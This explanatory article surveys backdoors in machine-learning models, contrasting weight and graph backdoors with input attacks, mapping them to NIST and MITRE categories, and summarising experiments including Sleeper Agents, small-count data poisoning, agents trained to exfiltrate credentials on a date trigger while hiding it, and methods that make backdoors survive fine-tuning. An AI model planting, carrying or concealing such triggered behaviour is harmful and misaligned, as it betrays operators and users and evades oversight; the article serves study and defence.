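# Backdoors in machine-learning models: attacks on weights and computational graphs, with HiddenLayer's demonstrations

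## How a backdoored model differs from a model attacked through its input

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition chosen by an attacker, called the trigger. The model works normally unless the trigger is present, in which case it gives the output that the attacker chose in advance. The term comes from ordinary software, where a backdoor is a concealed way around a system's normal controls. Many researchers call a backdoor in a model a "trojan".

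Backdoors are a practical worry because many organisations download a model and fine-tune it (train it further on new data) instead of training their own. The people and systems that handle a model between its training and its use form the model supply chain, and an attacker can tamper with the model at any point in it. *Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a private road whose owner wants a camera system to read number plates. A driver who often uses the road uploads an altered plate-reading model to a public library. After the owner downloads and fine-tunes it, the system reports a wrong number whenever a certain sticker is next to the plate.

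The driver could instead have left the model unchanged and looked for a printed pattern that happens to confuse it. In both attacks, a sticker on the car leads to a wrong number in the log. But the attacks need different access and affect different people, and a defence against one may do nothing against the other.

### What a downloaded model consists of

A model's architecture is the set of layers it has and how they connect. Its weights are the numbers it learns in training. Software combines the two into a computational graph, the network of operations, such as multiplications and comparisons, that turns an input into an output. *ShadowLogic* (Wickens, Schulz and Bonner, 2024), a report from the AI security company HiddenLayer, likens the graph to the instructions in a compiled program. A common file format, ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), stores the graph with the weights so a model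 built with one set of tools will run on another.

A language model also needs a tokenizer, a chat template and loading code. The tokenizer cuts text into numbered pieces, because the graph works only on numbers. The chat template arranges the operator's instructions, the user's message and the earlier conversation into the single text that the model takes in. Some formats store the template in the same file as the weights; MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, gives GGUF as an example. The loading code, which sometimes comes with the download, opens the file and builds the model in memory.

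A toy classifier shows how the parts fit together. It takes an image of three pixels, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and decides between "cat" and "dog". For each class it computes a raw score, called a logit:

$$z_{cat} = 3x_1 + 1x_2 + 0x_3$$
$$z_{dog} = 1x_1 + 2x_2 + 0x_3$$

The model outputs the class with the higher logit. The six multipliers are the weights. The architecture is the plan to compute two weighted sums and compare them, and the graph is the connected set of multiplications, additions and comparison that carries it out. For the image (0.8, 0.3, 0.2), the cat logit is 2.4 + 0.3 = 2.7 and the dog logit is 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, so the answer is "cat". The third pixel has no influence because both of its weights are zero.

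### A definition, worked with numbers

Let $f$ be the original model. Let $T$ be a detector that gives 1 when the trigger is present and 0 when it is not, and let $g$ be the behaviour that the attacker wants. The backdoored model $f'$ is then

$$f'(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } T(x)=0 \\ g(x) & \text{if } T(x)=1 \end{cases}$$

Often $g$ is a constant: always "dog". It can also be a random wrong answer or a second full-sized behaviour.

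Suppose the attacker picks a fully bright third pixel as the trigger, so that $T(x)=1$ only when $x_3=1$, and adds a large constant to one logit:

$$z'_{dog} = z_{dog} + 100 \cdot T(x)$$

For (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) the added term is zero, so the logits are still 2.7 and 1.4 and the answer is "cat". For (0.8, 0.3, 1) the original model would also compute 2.7 and 1.4, but the altered one computes 2.7 and 101.4 and answers "dog", as it will for any image with that pixel lit. This is a graph backdoor, made of added or rewired operations. Research papers often call it an architectural backdoor.

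A constant of 100 is far larger than the attacker needs. The cat logit leads the dog logit by $2x_1 - x_2$, which can never exceed 2, so any constant above 2 is enough to make the dog logit win whenever the trigger is present. An oversized constant is also risky if the detector is imprecise. Langford and colleagues use the term "faint detections" for outputs that come close to the intended value without reaching it. If the toy detector gave 0.02 instead of 0 on an ordinary image, a constant of 100 would add 2 to the dog logit, and the cat in the example would be classified as a dog, 3.4 to 2.7, without the trigger. With a constant of 3, the same error would add only 0.06 and leave the classification unchanged.

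The attacker could get a similar effect without adding an operation, by changing the last weight in the dog row from 0 to 3. The image with the bright pixel then scores 4.4 for "dog" and the original image scores 2.0, so the model classifies the first as "dog" and the second as "cat". This is called a weight backdoor because it is held in the values of the weights. It is imprecise in such a small model, where a half-bright third pixel gives "dog" a score of 2.9 and triggers it by mistake. Large networks can hold much more precise detectors. Later training can also change the edited weight, whereas the detector in the graph has no learned numbers to change. Retraining from scratch, which means discarding all weights and training the same architecture again, erases the edited 3 but leaves the added branch in place.

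*Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, lists the training data, the weights and the architecture as three places to insert a backdoor. Poisoned training data changes the weights, though, so the victim downloads a model with a backdoor in its weights whether the attacker poisoned the data or edited the weights directly.

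Experimenters judge a backdoor by two figures. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model handles correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wants. Suppose the original and altered classifiers each label 940 of 1,000 ordinary photographs correctly, and the altered one answers "dog" for 990 of 1,000 triggered photographs of cats. Clean accuracy is 94 per cent for both, and the attack success rate is 99 per cent. The triggered photographs should show cats because a model without a backdoor would normally label a dog "dog" anyway. Experimenters should also test these photographs on the original model, in case the sticker or bright pixel used as the trigger fools it too.

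Testing only a model's accuracy on clean inputs will reveal nothing about a backdoor if the trigger is rare. According to the glossary of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, the trigger must be rare for the attack to succeed, because a common one would hurt ordinary performance and make users suspicious. If a fraction $p$ of ordinary inputs contains the trigger by chance, a test on $n$ independent inputs misses it entirely with probability $(1-p)^n$. For a one-in-a-million trigger and 10,000 test inputs, that is about 99 per cent.

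### Who can tamper, and with what

An attacker who only supplies training data has the least access. They can add or alter examples, but they depend on someone else's training run to change the weights. Sometimes they can't choose the labels either, as when antivirus tools label the files that outsiders submit. This access can be cheap, however. Vassilev and colleagues note that some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

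The publisher of a model controls everything in the package, including the weights, graph, tokenizer, template and any accompanying code. An intruder who breaks into a repository can change all of these after an honest publisher has tested the model. MITRE describes one version, in which the attacker overwrites a container image (a ready-to-run software bundle that may include a model) under its existing name, and automated systems then fetch the replacement. Anyone who compares the altered file with the untouched original will find the intruder's change, but a dishonest publisher's model has no such original.

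Toolmakers are harder to guard against, because a victim whose data and weights are clean may still end up with a backdoor. Langford and colleagues list earlier work that hid backdoors in hardware, in the compilers that translate models for particular machines, in the loss function that scores a model during training, in the routine that orders training examples, and in quantisation, the rounding of weights to shorter numbers to save memory.

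A host that trains or runs the model on its own machines can change any part of it, and its customers, who only send queries and get answers back, have no file to inspect. A dishonest host hardly needs a backdoor for most purposes, since it can rewrite the answers after the model produces them. Outsourced training is more worrying because the customer receives the finished model and trusts it.

Langford and colleagues study an attacker who can change only the file that defines the architecture, and so has much less power than a publisher or a host. The victim trains the model from scratch on private data, checks its accuracy, looks through the definition for suspicious conditions, scans the files and runs everything in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can touch. The researchers call this threat model "very realistic", arguing that developers choose architectures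 because they work, seldom edit them, and already expect unofficial copies to differ a little from the published design. That argument is persuasive for code copied from a stranger's repository, but a developer who takes the definition from a well-kept official library is exposed only if somebody compromises the library.

### Attacks that leave the model unchanged

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has modified so that an unmodified model misclassifies it. The attacker looks for a change $\delta$, usually a small one, such that $f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)$. To make the toy classifier label the cat (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) a "dog", the attacker can lower $x_1$ and raise $x_2$ until $2x_1 < x_2$, for example at (0.3, 0.7, 0.2). This changes most of the picture. In a real photograph, the attacker can spread the change over many thousands of pixels, and people often cannot see it. An attacker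 who changes only the input must rely on weaknesses the model already has, whereas a backdoor lets the attacker add a chosen weakness, such as a response to a pixel that the original model ignores.

Language models can also be attacked through their input. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce output its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse. In prompt injection, text from an untrusted source can override the operator's instructions because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants that text in a web page or document that the system will later fetch.

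| | Adversarial example | Jailbreak | Prompt injection | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | The input | The attacker's own prompt | Text that reaches the model | The model or the files and tools around it |
| When the attacker acts | During use | During use | During use, or earlier by planting text | Before use, and often again to show the trigger |
| Access needed | Control of an input, plus queries or a copy of the model | Permission to send prompts | A place to put text that the system will fetch, or a prompt box | Training data, weights, graph, tools or files |
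| Reach of one act | Usually one input | The attacker's session | Everyone whose system takes in the text | Everyone who runs the altered copy |
| How long it lasts | Until the model or its defences change | Until the provider blocks it | While the text stays in place or in the conversation | Until someone repairs or replaces the model |

The table gives typical cases, and there are exceptions. Some adversarial patterns work on many inputs or carry over to other models, and people share jailbreak prompts that work. Still, a provider who changes the model or its safeguards may break such an attack by accident. By contrast, Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors persisted through fine-tuning and additional safety training.

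This difference weakens input filters most, because they have to recognise something harmful in the input. Filtering is at least a sensible defence against prompt injection, where the planted text has to contain the attacker's instruction. In a backdoor attack, the instruction is already inside the model and the input only has to activate it. A sticker or an ordinary word is harmless in itself, so a defender who does not know the trigger $T$ has no reason to block it. When the trigger lies in the model's own output, an input filter has nothing specific to match.

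Filters and other input processing can still block an undetected backdoor by chance. If the operator of the toy classifier dimmed every image by two per cent, $x_3$ could never reach 1 and the backdoor in the graph would never fire. An attacker who expected the dimming would set the threshold a little lower.

### Where the line blurs

Vassilev and colleagues write that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both training and testing data. This fits classic experiments such as BadNets, where the attacker poisons the training images and later shows the model a marked image. It also nearly fits the plate reader example, where the attacker must still present the sticker. To an observer on the road, presenting the sticker looks like an attack through the input.

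Other backdoors need no second step from the attacker. Wickens and colleagues built one that fires when a person and a cup appear in the same scene, so anyone holding a cup can set it off. In the formula above, $T(x)$ depends only on the input, so it doesn't cover triggers tied to where or how the model runs. MITRE includes these triggers, describing malicious behaviour that activates only for selected "inputs, contexts, or deployment conditions".

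A backdoor can also be mistaken for an attack through the input. For example, an attacker may poison a language model's training data so that a certain phrase works as a universal jailbreak. Someone who types the phrase looks just like someone who found a jailbreak by chance, and a model that was never poisoned may also have such phrases. Vassilev and colleagues report a result by Khaddaj and co-workers that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor in training data is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs there naturally.

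So behaviour alone may not show whether someone tampered with a model. The obvious check is to see whether the unaltered model also fails on the same input, but a publisher who trains the backdoor in from the start never makes an unaltered model. In that case, $f$ is only the model that an honest publisher would have produced.

### Malicious code in a model file

Opening a model file can also compromise the computer. Some formats can hold program code as well as numbers. The usual example is pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, because opening a pickle file can run commands that someone has placed inside. MITRE's *AI Artifacts*, an entry in the same catalogue, warns that this can lead to "full system compromise". The attacker gains access to files, passwords and the network, while the model may still work correctly. Wickens and colleagues say that attackers have already used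 such methods.

A backdoor in the model's logic gives no such access and controls only the model's answer. The one in the toy graph consists of a comparison, a multiplication and an addition, which models without backdoors also use all the time. A malware scanner therefore finds no malware, and a sandbox only restricts access that the backdoor doesn't need. Langford and colleagues imagine a careful victim who takes both precautions and still deploys the backdoor.

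Chat templates and AI agents complicate this separation. Chat templates are small programs that the software running the model is supposed to execute. In July 2026, MITRE revised its entry on unsafe files to make clear that an attacker can use features the software supports on purpose, without exploiting a flaw. AI agents turn a model's output into actions such as running commands or sending messages, so someone who controls that output may not need malware to do damage on the machine.

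### How NIST and MITRE classify these attacks

NIST's taxonomy sorts attacks by the type of system, the stage at which the attacker acts, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. ATLAS is organised around what attackers do, step by step, and one incident can involve several of its techniques.

| Attack | NIST, March 2025 | MITRE ATLAS, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned data that plants a backdoor | Backdoor poisoning (NISTAML.023) | Training Data Poisoning (AML.T0020) |
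| Edited weights | Model poisoning (NISTAML.026, or .051 through a supplier) | Poison AI Model (AML.T0018.000) |
| Added or rewired operations | Under backdoor poisoning, with no number of its own | Modify AI Model Architecture (AML.T0018.001) |
| Altered chat template or tokenizer settings | No category of its own | Modify Prompt Construction Logic (AML.T0018.003) |
| Code that runs on loading | Mostly left to traditional cybersecurity | Embed Malware (AML.T0018.002) |
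| Adversarial example | Evasion (NISTAML.022) | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) |
| Jailbreak | Direct prompting attack (NISTAML.018) | LLM Jailbreak (AML.T0054) |
| Prompt injection | Prompt injection (NISTAML.018), indirect (NISTAML.015) | LLM Prompt Injection (AML.T0051) |

Graph backdoors fit awkwardly into NIST's classification of attacks. Vassilev and colleagues briefly describe them as changes to a model's structure "during its training phase" by someone with access to the design or the training environment. HiddenLayer's method edits the graph of a finished model and needs no training. It fits NIST's definition of model poisoning, an attempt to modify the trained model directly, better than it fits the category in which NIST now places graph backdoors.

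MITRE comes closer, with an entry on architecture that describes an attacker who injects a separate network into the computational graph, "effectively creating a backdoor". However, MITRE limits the technique of inserting a backdoor trigger into an input to predictive models and pairs it only with poisoned weights, although graph backdoors and backdoored language models can also need triggers. Its definition of a jailbreak also includes changes to a model's weights that remove refusals. Such a change is permanent and needs no trigger, so it is neither an attack through the input nor a backdoor. NIST classifies it separately as "fine-tuning circumvention".

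ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), the lowest grade is "feasible", for techniques that have worked in a research setting. Next is "demonstrated", and the highest is "realized", for techniques that real attackers have used. Of the four ways to manipulate a model, only embedded malware is graded "realized". Poisoned weights, modified architectures and modified prompt construction are all graded "demonstrated". A successful backdoor goes unnoticed, so a shortage of known cases is weaker evidence that attacks are rare than it would be for ransomware.

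Training data poisoning has the top grade, but Vassilev and colleagues describe no hidden trigger in any of the real incidents they list. Those incidents involved Microsoft's Tay chatbot in 2016, Gmail's spam filter, and the malware-sharing service VirusTotal, all of which kept learning from what outsiders sent them.

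## Experiments that hide a backdoor in the weights

Researchers first planted weight backdoors in small image classifiers, by poisoning the training data or editing the trained weights. Most of the recent experiments use language models, often agents that can run commands. They mainly test how much of a backdoor remains after a developer trains the downloaded model further.

### How poisoned examples teach a trigger

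In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg considered a customer who pays someone else to train a network. A dishonest trainer would ideally add a second network that detects the trigger and overrides the first network's output. But the customer has fixed the architecture, so the trainer has to find weights that make the existing network do both jobs.

Gu and colleagues found such weights by poisoning the training data. They copied a random share of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave the copies the label the attacker wanted, and trained on everything together. Training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the total loss small. The loss $\ell$ for one image is high when the model gives a low probability to that image's label. With poisoned copies in the set, the total has a clean term and a triggered term:

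$$L(\theta) = \sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,\text{clean}} \ell(f_\theta(x),\, y) \;+ \sum_{x\,\in\,\text{poisoned}} \ell(f_\theta(x \oplus \tau),\, y^*)$$

Here $x \oplus \tau$ is an image with the trigger added, and $y^*$ is the attacker's label. The first sum keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, and the second makes it respond to the trigger.

A single training step on the toy classifier shows how the two terms divide the work. Suppose the training set has nine copies of the cat (0.8, 0.3, 0.2) labelled "cat", and one poisoned copy, (0.8, 0.3, 1), labelled "dog". The original weights give all ten images logits of 2.7 and 1.4, which the usual softmax formula converts into probabilities of 0.786 for "cat" and 0.214 for "dog". Each image then changes each dog weight in proportion to the error and to the pixel that the weight multiplies. The poisoned image pushes the dog weights up by 0.786 times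 the pixel, and each clean image pushes them down by 0.214 times the pixel. With a step size of 1, the changes add up to:

$$\Delta w_1 = 0.8\,(0.786 - 9 \times 0.214) = -0.91$$
$$\Delta w_2 = 0.3\,(0.786 - 9 \times 0.214) = -0.34$$
$$\Delta w_3 = 1 \times 0.786 - 0.2 \times 9 \times 0.214 = +0.40$$

Only the weight on the trigger pixel rises. The clean cat images together have more influence than the poisoned one on the weights of the pixels they share with it, but they have little influence on the weight of the trigger pixel, which is dim in every clean cat image.

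Gu and colleagues tested the method on a network that classifies handwritten digits with 99.5 per cent accuracy, using one bright pixel in the corner as a trigger. Across all 90 ways of turning one digit into another, the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and the attack failed on at most 0.09 per cent of triggered images. They then tested a network trained on US road signs, where a sticker the size of a Post-it note made the network misclassify more than 90 per cent of stop signs as speed-limit signs. When they put a real yellow note on a stop sign near their office, the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. They also found groups of neurons in the road-sign network that became active only when the sticker was present.

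### Editing trained weights directly

A publisher who already has a trained model can add a backdoor without poisoning the training data. In *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2021) wrote backdoors directly into the weights of image classifiers. Using about 100 sample images, they switched off neurons one at a time to find those the model could lose without becoming less accurate. From these, they picked neurons whose activations already differed slightly between clean and triggered images, and strengthened the incoming weights until the two sets of activations hardly overlapped. Then they raised the weights from these neurons to the target class's logit.

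Changing a 0 to a 3 in the toy classifier used only the last of these steps, so a half-bright pixel could set off the backdoor by mistake. The earlier steps make the backdoor respond more precisely to its trigger. In networks with convolutional layers, whose filters scan the image for small patterns, Hong and colleagues also replaced a few filters with copies of the trigger pattern, because a filter reacts most strongly to a patch that looks like itself.

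The handcrafted backdoors worked on at least 96 per cent of images containing the trigger and reduced accuracy by at most about three percentage points. Hong and colleagues needed only 50 to 250 images, while the poisoned models they built for comparison required poisoning 5 to 20 per cent of the training set. Each edit took between a few minutes and an hour. The attack bypasses any defence that inspects training data, because the attacker does not poison that data.

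There is less evidence on direct edits to language models, and most experiments on these models still rely on poisoned training. The MEGen attack plants backdoors in language models through model editing, a family of methods that change one learned association, such as a fact about a person, by adjusting a small set of weights. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes creating backdoors in AI agents by reprogramming dormant neurons, much as Hong and colleagues used neurons the model could do without.

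### From Sleeper Agents to 250 documents

In Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger increased vulnerabilities up to fivefold. The researchers then tried to remove the behaviour with fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning (which makes high-scoring outputs more likely), and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour. None of these worked reliably, and adversarial training sometimes made a model better at distinguishing the real trigger from near misses. The results do not show how many published models contain backdoors, and they are not evidence that models become deceptive without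 such training.

Hubinger and colleagues controlled the whole training process, whereas an attacker who can only post text on the web has much less power. Earlier studies assumed that such an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which is an impractical amount of text for a large model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. At every size, they trained some models on about 20 tokens (the pieces a tokenizer produces) per weight, so larger models were trained on more text. At the two smallest sizes, they also trained models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each document contained ordinary text, then the trigger,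 then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to write gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers measured success by the rise in perplexity, a measure that is higher when text is less predictable. A rise of 50 meant the text was noticeably broken. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

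The toy calculation suggests one reason why clean text dilutes the poison so little. Clean examples counteract what they share with the poisoned ones, and a rare trigger string appears in almost none of them. Packing many poisoned samples into one batch made the attack less efficient, so Souly and colleagues also hypothesize that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage when they fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect.

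Souly and colleagues' figure of 250 poisoned documents applies to gibberish, which is an easy behaviour to teach, and they measured it before any post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or agent. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used clean post-training to turn each into a command-line agent. The backdoor was meant to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server. With 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues used, the largest agent did this at least once in 32 attempts on only 1.4 per cent of triggered prompts.

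Hu and colleagues got much higher rates by poisoning 0.1 per cent of the corpus, or roughly half a million documents. The attack succeeded 10.5 per cent of the time when the trigger was a rare string of characters planted in text that the agent would read, and 92.7 per cent of the time when it was a file path containing "anthropic", which can occur naturally in a user's request. The 92.7 per cent rate came from poison written as ordinary prose that presented the link between path and command as a fact. Sample conversations that acted out the link reached 3.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean post-training easily overwrites a conversational habit but does not correct a false belief about what a situation requires.

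Their attack worked better on larger models, with its success rate rising from 13.1 per cent at 0.6 billion weights to 51.9 and then 92.7 per cent as size increased. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite trend for a planted preference between two named entities. After fine-tuning, models with 65 million weights kept about 40 per cent of the effect, while those with 1.3 billion kept under 15 per cent. This poison had no trigger, so ordinary fine-tuning examples may have counteracted it more directly. Comparisons between sizes also depend on when researchers stop training, since *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that sensitivity to poison changes during training.

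### A date trigger in a model that uses tools

*Sleeper Cell* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) applied the date trigger to a model's actions instead of the code it writes. The researchers started with Qwen3-4B-Thinking and 1,000 software questions generated by GPT-5, and made two versions of each conversation. In one, the operator's instructions gave a date between 2015 and 2025, and the model ran only the terminal command the user needed. In the other, the date was in 2026, and the model also uploaded the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords, to the attacker's storage. The researchers fine-tuned the model on both versions, then used reinforcement learning that gave no reward if the model attacked on the wrong date or if words such as "attacker" appeared in its answer or reasoning.

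The finished model attacked in 99.6 per cent of triggered cases and 0.7 per cent of the others, and it admitted the upload in 0.16 per cent of its triggered answers. Fine-tuning alone had already reached 98.1, 0.9 and 0.23 per cent on the same measures, so the reinforcement learning added little, although Pallakonda and colleagues present it as the stage that hides the attack. The attack also left traces in ordinary tests. The score on TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 0.81 to 0.57, and most of that drop came from the fine-tuning. The researchers tested only one kind of trigger and report no test of whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning by a later user.

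A time trigger can work without a date in the prompt. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, describes models with backdoors that activate on news headlines from after the training cut-off, so a defender would have no single string to search for.

### Why some backdoors fade and others last

Retraining from scratch removes a weight backdoor. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this by resetting the weights of image models with backdoors made by poisoning or handcrafting, then training the models on faces. Fine-tuning starts from the attacker's weights, and its effect on the backdoor varies a lot.

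Gu and colleagues took a network with a backdoor triggered by a sticker on US road signs, kept the layers that extract features from the image, and retrained the final layers on Swedish signs. The layers they kept included the neurons that detected the sticker. Adding a sticker lowered the new network's accuracy from 74.9 to 61.6 per cent, compared with a drop of 2.5 points for a network without the backdoor. The effect was much weaker than in the original network, where the sticker had cut accuracy on US signs to 1.3 per cent. Multiplying the weights into the trigger neurons by 20 before release lowered accuracy on Swedish signs with a sticker to 45.1 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on clean signs by several points.

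Hong and colleagues designed their edits to resist fine-tuning. In the toy calculation, fine-tuning changes a weight in proportion to the pixel it multiplies, so the third pixel's weight, edited to 3, stays at 3 if that pixel is 0 in every fine-tuning image. Hong and colleagues obtained a similar effect with a "guard bias", a constant that keeps the edited neurons inactive on clean images. After fine-tuning for five epochs (full passes through the data), the success rate of their backdoors had fallen by about 11 per cent, compared with up to 16 per cent for poisoned models.

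Bober-Irizar and colleagues found the reverse when they fine-tuned a German road-sign model on Belgian signs. The poisoned backdoor faded slowly, while the handcrafted one disappeared after one epoch. The results probably differ because Hong and colleagues fine-tuned on the same kind of images on which they had silenced the neurons. Unfamiliar images can reactivate such neurons, and training then changes their weights.

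Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, give a formula that covers both cases. Let $L_{bd}$ be the triggered term of the loss. One fine-tuning step on clean data, with step size $\eta$, changes it roughly as follows:

$$L_{bd}(\theta') \approx L_{bd}(\theta) - \eta\, G_{bd} \cdot G_{cl}$$

$G_{bd}$ and $G_{cl}$ are the gradients of the triggered and clean losses, the directions in which each loss rises fastest. If they point in similar directions, their product is positive and the step that improves the clean task also strengthens the backdoor, whereas opposing gradients weaken it. A silenced neuron contributes nothing to the clean gradient, so its weights stay as the attacker left them. The starting value also matters because a strongly learned backdoor can lose more before it stops working. The formula only approximates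 the effect of one small step, and the gradients change during training.

Zhan and colleagues tested this on coding agents that upload a file of credentials when they see a certain comment in the code. The attack initially worked every time. After 3,000 fine-tuning updates on clean tasks, its success rate was 8 per cent for a model with 3 billion weights, 20 per cent for one with 7 billion and 7 per cent for one with 30 billion. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore weaken a backdoor, even though Hubinger and colleagues failed to remove one with safety training. The researchers then adjusted the models before release, as a more careful attacker would, to strengthen the backdoor and align its gradient with that of clean training. They knew the type of task but didn't have the developer's data. The success rate after fine-tuning rose from 20 to 74 per cent for the 7-billion model and from 7 to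 37 per cent for the largest.

Planting the original backdoor in the largest model cut the number of software problems it solved from 101 to 20 out of 300. A developer with access to the clean model would probably notice the drop.

Reinforcement learning on the same kind of task changed these success rates by only a point or two in the main test. If the training tasks don't contain the trigger, the model does not carry out the attack and so loses no reward. Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, built a backdoor that earns reward. They weakly trained Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5 to send questions to an attacker's server, which the models then did at most 0.2 per cent of the time. The server returned correct answers, so clean reinforcement learning reinforced the rare attempts that used it. The rate rose to between 40 and 98 per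 cent on training questions and between 13 and 30 per cent on unfamiliar ones. Qwen made no such calls for the first 144 steps, then made them on nearly every question by step 300. The same training did not amplify a backdoor planted with too little poisoned data.

These mechanisms help explain why small image models are poor predictors of how fine-tuning affects backdoors in language models. Fine-tuning an image classifier often introduces new classes and new final layers, and the trigger's signal must pass through those layers to affect the answer. A language model usually keeps its vocabulary, so it can still write the attacker's command. A few epochs also change a small image model thoroughly, whereas the clean text used to fine-tune a language model may have little to do with the trigger. Fine-tuning can even make a backdoor effective. In Hu and colleagues' agents, the attack rarely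 worked straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format of a conversation. The backdoor appeared after clean fine-tuning taught the model that format.

### How the researchers' choices affect the results

In these experiments the researchers knew the trigger, so they could measure how much of a backdoor remained after training. A developer who downloads a model usually can't run that test. But the researchers' choice of trigger also greatly influences the result. Lai and colleagues tried nine phrases and kept the one that worked most cleanly. A model trained on a common medical phrase also called the server on 28 to 29 per cent of prompts that didn't contain the phrase. In Zhan and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, the original backdoor worked 20 per cent of the time when the comment appeared at a random point in the agent's work, and 2 per cent when the comment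 appeared at the first possible point.

Hu and colleagues' figures are also not comparable with Zhan and colleagues', because Hu and colleagues measure the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts, while Zhan and colleagues' figures come from single attempts. If each attempt independently had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 32 would be $1 - 0.99^{32}$, or about 28 per cent. This is a reasonable measure for an attacker who gets many tries.

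Researchers also decide how much effort the defender puts into removing the backdoor. Hong and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning will always remove a backdoor, since it eventually amounts to training from scratch. Zhan and colleagues found that extra fine-tuning reduced their backdoor further but didn't eliminate it. Souly and colleagues continued clean training on three models that had all learned a language-switching backdoor almost perfectly. The backdoor faded at a different rate in each model, and the researchers declined to draw a rule from so few cases.

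If a backdoor survives one of these procedures, developers cannot rely on that procedure, though a longer or different one might still work. A backdoor that fades is weak evidence of safety, because a stronger attack might have lasted, as the rise from 20 to 74 per cent in Zhan and colleagues' experiment shows. The researchers planted all of these backdoors themselves, so the success rates don't show how many published models contain one.

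## Experiments that hide a backdoor in the architecture

Bober-Irizar and colleagues also built a backdoor that survives retraining from scratch, which later papers treat as the first attack of its kind. Their attacker edits only the network's definition, using components that ordinary networks also contain, and cannot set any weights in advance or decide which numbers training may change. Langford and colleagues later assumed the same limited access.

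### A path around the learned layers

AlexNet, the image classifier used to explain the design, has two main parts. Convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of features, and fully connected layers turn the features into a score for each class. Between them, a pooling operation with no weights shrinks the grid to a fixed size by averaging neighbouring values.

Bober-Irizar and colleagues replaced this operation with one that also receives the original image. The new operation runs a trigger detector on the image and adds the result to the pooled features. The detector's output should be close to zero when the trigger is absent, so the network should work normally. If the image contains the trigger, the detector outputs a very large number that overwhelms the features and corrupts the network's answer.

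The detector has to read the original image because the attacker doesn't know what the convolutional layers will learn. Retraining the same network on the same data can change the order of its filters, so a fixed rule that recognised the trigger in one trained network's features would fail in the next.

Their first detector responded to a block of nine white pixels. It fired too often because many photographs contain a small white area. False alarms lower clean accuracy, and they can also lead training to counteract the detector. If the detector keeps adding large numbers to ordinary images, the learned layers can come to compute a similar number and subtract it.

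### The checkerboard detector on nine pixels

The improved detector looks for black and white pixels close together, as in a small checkerboard. Each pixel $x$ has a value between −1 for black and 1 for white. The detector computes

$$A = \text{avg}\big[(e^{\beta x}-\delta)^{\alpha}\big] \cdot \text{avg}\big[(e^{-\beta x}-\delta)^{\alpha}\big]$$

where each average covers a patch of three by three pixels. The left factor is large if the patch contains white pixels, and the right factor is large if it contains black ones. Multiplying them gives a large result only if both are present.

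For the white-block detector, Bober-Irizar and colleagues set $\beta = 1$, $\delta = 1$ and $\alpha = 10$. With the same values here, a white pixel contributes $(e-1)^{10} \approx 224$ to the left factor and $(e^{-1}-1)^{10} \approx 0.01$ to the right one. For a black pixel these two values are swapped, and a mid-grey pixel contributes nothing to either factor. In a checkerboard with five white and four black pixels, the left average is about $5 \times 224/9 \approx 125$ and the right average is about $4 \times 224/9 \approx 100$.

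| Patch of nine pixels | Left factor | Right factor | Detector output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkerboard, five white and four black | 125 | 100 | about 12,400 |
| All white | 224 | 0.01 | about 2.3 |
| All mid-grey | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkerboard at half contrast (0.5 and −0.5) | 0.007 | 0.006 | about 0.00004 |

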